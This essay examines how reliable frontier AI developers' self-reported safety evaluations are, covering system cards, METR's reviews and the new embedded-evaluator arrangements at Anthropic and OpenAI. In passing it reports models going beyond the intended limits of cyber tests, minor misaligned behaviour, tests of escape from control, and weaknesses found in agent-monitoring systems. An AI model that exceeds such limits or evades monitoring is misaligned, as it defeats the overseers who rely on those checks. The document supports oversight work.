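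This result applies only to exam-style benchmarks. Two of the six benchmarks supplied 89% of the questions, and the sample included no coding tests and nothing like AISI's simulated networks. Developers may well have tested for loss of control in other ways, but a reader given only high scores on benchmarks like these learns almost nothing about whether the model could escape control.

### What a system card lets a reader check

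Anthropic discloses more than most developers. Its agent Claude Code was the only one for which Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety questions. Anthropic's system cards are therefore a favourable case for judging how far self-reporting can be relied on.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, concludes from internal tests that these models have the strongest cyber capabilities of any the company has released. Outsiders could run some of these tests, such as ExploitGym, on the public version of a model, but they would need Anthropic's permission to repeat them with the safeguards off.

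In the card, Anthropic also raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cyber tests. Readers can follow this reasoning but cannot recalculate the rating, because it is a judgement.

The card reports that METR's outside testing produced findings "consistent with" Anthropic's assessment. Readers can learn little from this without METR's own account, because METR's tests do not always give a clear result, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR often publishes separately. METR's *Updates* lists a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model, so customers could compare the two accounts from the start.

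Some conclusions in developers' reports depend on earlier ones. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already rated as very low risk, and that it showed no new worrying signs of misalignment. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low in its August risk report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Arguing by comparison saves work, and the Code allows it, but any mistake about the first model carries over to the next.

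Some errors are also easier for readers to spot than others. Anthropic (2026) later corrected a summary in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that gave the alignment risk as "low" where the main text gave it as "very low", a mismatch that anyone who read both passages could have noticed. The company also corrected its account of a benchmark, which had included a grading change not yet made when it ran the published tests, an error that only someone with access to the test software could have found.

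METR's reviews are better evidence because METR has checked Anthropic's arguments using some non-public material. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that there was very little risk because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

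METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it pointed to some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

In both cases, METR accepted the developer's conclusion but not all of the reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because weak reasoning that led to a true conclusion about one model could lead to a false one about the next, and a reader who sees only the report cannot tell whether its conclusion is true.

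### The argument against self-reports

The case against relying on developers' own reports has five premises:

1. The developer chooses which tests to run.
2. It sets the score at which a risk becomes unacceptable.
3. It decides when to stop testing.
4. It decides which results other people see.
5. It earns money by releasing the model and loses money by delaying.

Critics conclude that the reports will tend to make models look safer than they are.

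Developers do have this control over testing and disclosure, although signatories of the Code must justify their criteria and give the AI Office all the relevant results. A developer can therefore mislead readers without making a false statement. Suppose the frontier developer runs its test on 40 simulated networks five times, and the model's true success rate is 40% each time. By chance alone, the lowest of the five results will average about 31%. If the developer publishes only that result in its system card, the number is accurate, but readers will think the model is well below the 40% threshold.

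The evidence that profit distorts the reports is more mixed. Anthropic's summary gave the wrong risk rating for Fable 5, but the error made the model look more dangerous, which suggests carelessness more than bias. According to rud.is, Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. Readers of its earlier reports could not have known about the gap until then, but a company that cared only about appearances could have kept quiet.

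Internal checks have delayed releases too. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, has said that the committee twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for more information held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's governance, quotes him and notes that the details emerged through a court case and that little is known about when or why this happened.

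These examples show that developers sometimes act against their commercial interest. They don't show how often, because outsiders mostly hear about such decisions when a developer chooses to reveal them. The argument is therefore a good reason to give self-reports less weight, but not to ignore them. A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous should get less weight than an admission that it can, because the model may have failed the test only because the testers did not draw out its full abilities.

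### The case for self-reports

Developers have more access to their models than anyone else. They can examine the training data, the model's internal activity and the records of every test, and can spend months doing so. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own test records, which no outsider could have done without the company's help.

However, a developer's staff can have full access to its systems and still all overlook the same weaknesses. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where two outsiders also had three weeks.

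Defenders of self-reporting also point out that few outsiders could do the evaluations instead. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, trying to keep up with an industry that releases new models ever faster. These groups are growing, and METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The shortage explains why regulators have to use developers' reports, but it does not make those reports more accurate.

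The need to protect secrets is a better argument. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR disclosed that someone had stolen one of its keys for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Outside testing can also cause incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two of its external partners.

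These risks justify background checks, restricted accounts and limits on what evaluators may publish, but not leaving a developer's claims unchecked, particularly as readers may need the information being kept secret. For example, the size of the training run devoted to hacking could be valuable to a competitor and also help explain why a model attacks things it should not.

Finally, a developer that misleads the Commission risks a fine. This should discourage invented results in a Model Report, but it does much less to prevent poor tests carried out in good faith. The power to fine also does not clearly cover a public system card, where a developer could leave out the four higher scores from the network test. The Commission also cannot punish a false statement until someone discovers it.

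### What different checks can verify

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, tries to combine self-reporting with outside checks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise. Companies must disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can verify their claims. Verification depends on having enough capable people, and the report says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation.

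The possible checks answer different doubts about a report.

| Check | What it can verify | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published samples | What the agent actually did in those runs | The developer may pick unrepresentative runs, and a few samples will miss rare behaviour |
| Outside replication | Whether another team gets a similar result | Both teams may use the same unsuitable test |
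| Audit of the process | Whether the developer followed its own rules | The rules may be too weak |
| Embedded evaluators | How the developer reached its conclusion, including from unpublished tests | The developer may restrict what they study or publish |
| Government testing | Dangerous abilities, including those that require classified knowledge to test | The results may stay secret, and officials may have no power to act on them |

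For the hiring agent, replication would be the most useful check. An employer could run the agent on 300 of its own past applications, with names and addresses replaced, and compare the error rate with the one the vendor reported. The employer would not need to see the model's training data or visit the vendor's offices.

Replication is harder for a frontier model. Outsiders need continued access to the version the developer tested, even after a newer one replaces it. They may also want to hide their questions so that the developer cannot train the next model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI, an auditing organisation led by a former OpenAI policy researcher, in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Hiding the prompts makes the outsider's score harder to inflate, but it would have little effect on which results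 a developer chooses to publish.

Audits vary in depth and subject. AVERI has defined four "AI Assurance Levels" and argues that a credible audit depends on deep and secure access to non-public information. From 2028, Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to undergo compliance audits, which have a narrower subject, and to publish summaries. Such an audit would not necessarily establish whether the frontier developer's 40% threshold was sensible, and the developer would choose and pay the auditor. The auditors under the White House accord will likewise examine controls, not the model's abilities.

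Reviews of a finished report can be slow. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, about ten and twelve weeks after the report's release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to oversee the company's mission, had the authority to request an external review of that report but had not done so.

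### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so they can see tests left out of its reports and ask staff why they made a decision. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give such evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks over terms as saying that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the sources' description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

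Ten days later, Anthropic had delivered much of what it had promised, at least to one evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may object to these publicly as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

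Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the part of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after this review.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

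- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that are only for internal use.
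- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These are useful projects with competent partners. Apollo and METR can examine unreleased material that no reader of a system card will see, and OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But thezvi is right that this falls short of Altman's pledge. The projects are brief, evaluators can speak only to certain staff, and none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. For example, the planned reports would probably not show whether the company stopped a test at the right moment.

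Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is better than saying nothing, but the public would still not know what the employee had said.

Staff may be reluctant to speak at all. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to working with external assessors.

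### How independent the evaluators are

Embedded evaluators depend on the company they are assessing for access and sometimes for money. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. An open letter from evaluators argues against this kind of arrangement because an evaluator with other contracts to lose may be slow to criticise.

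METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens. Those tokens can be worth a lot when a single test uses millions of them, and a company that disliked METR's findings could decline to provide them for its next model.

Publication can also depend on the developer. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can take the criticism in that post seriously, because OpenAI had good reason to want it removed. Omissions call for more caution, since a confidentiality agreement may prevent an evaluator from explaining them.

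METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer it depends on for access. Formal safeguards would be safer than relying on the character of particular organisations. A regulator could choose the evaluator, a common fund could pay for the work, and rules could stop the developer from ending access after an unfavourable report. The developer would still know its model better than the evaluator did.
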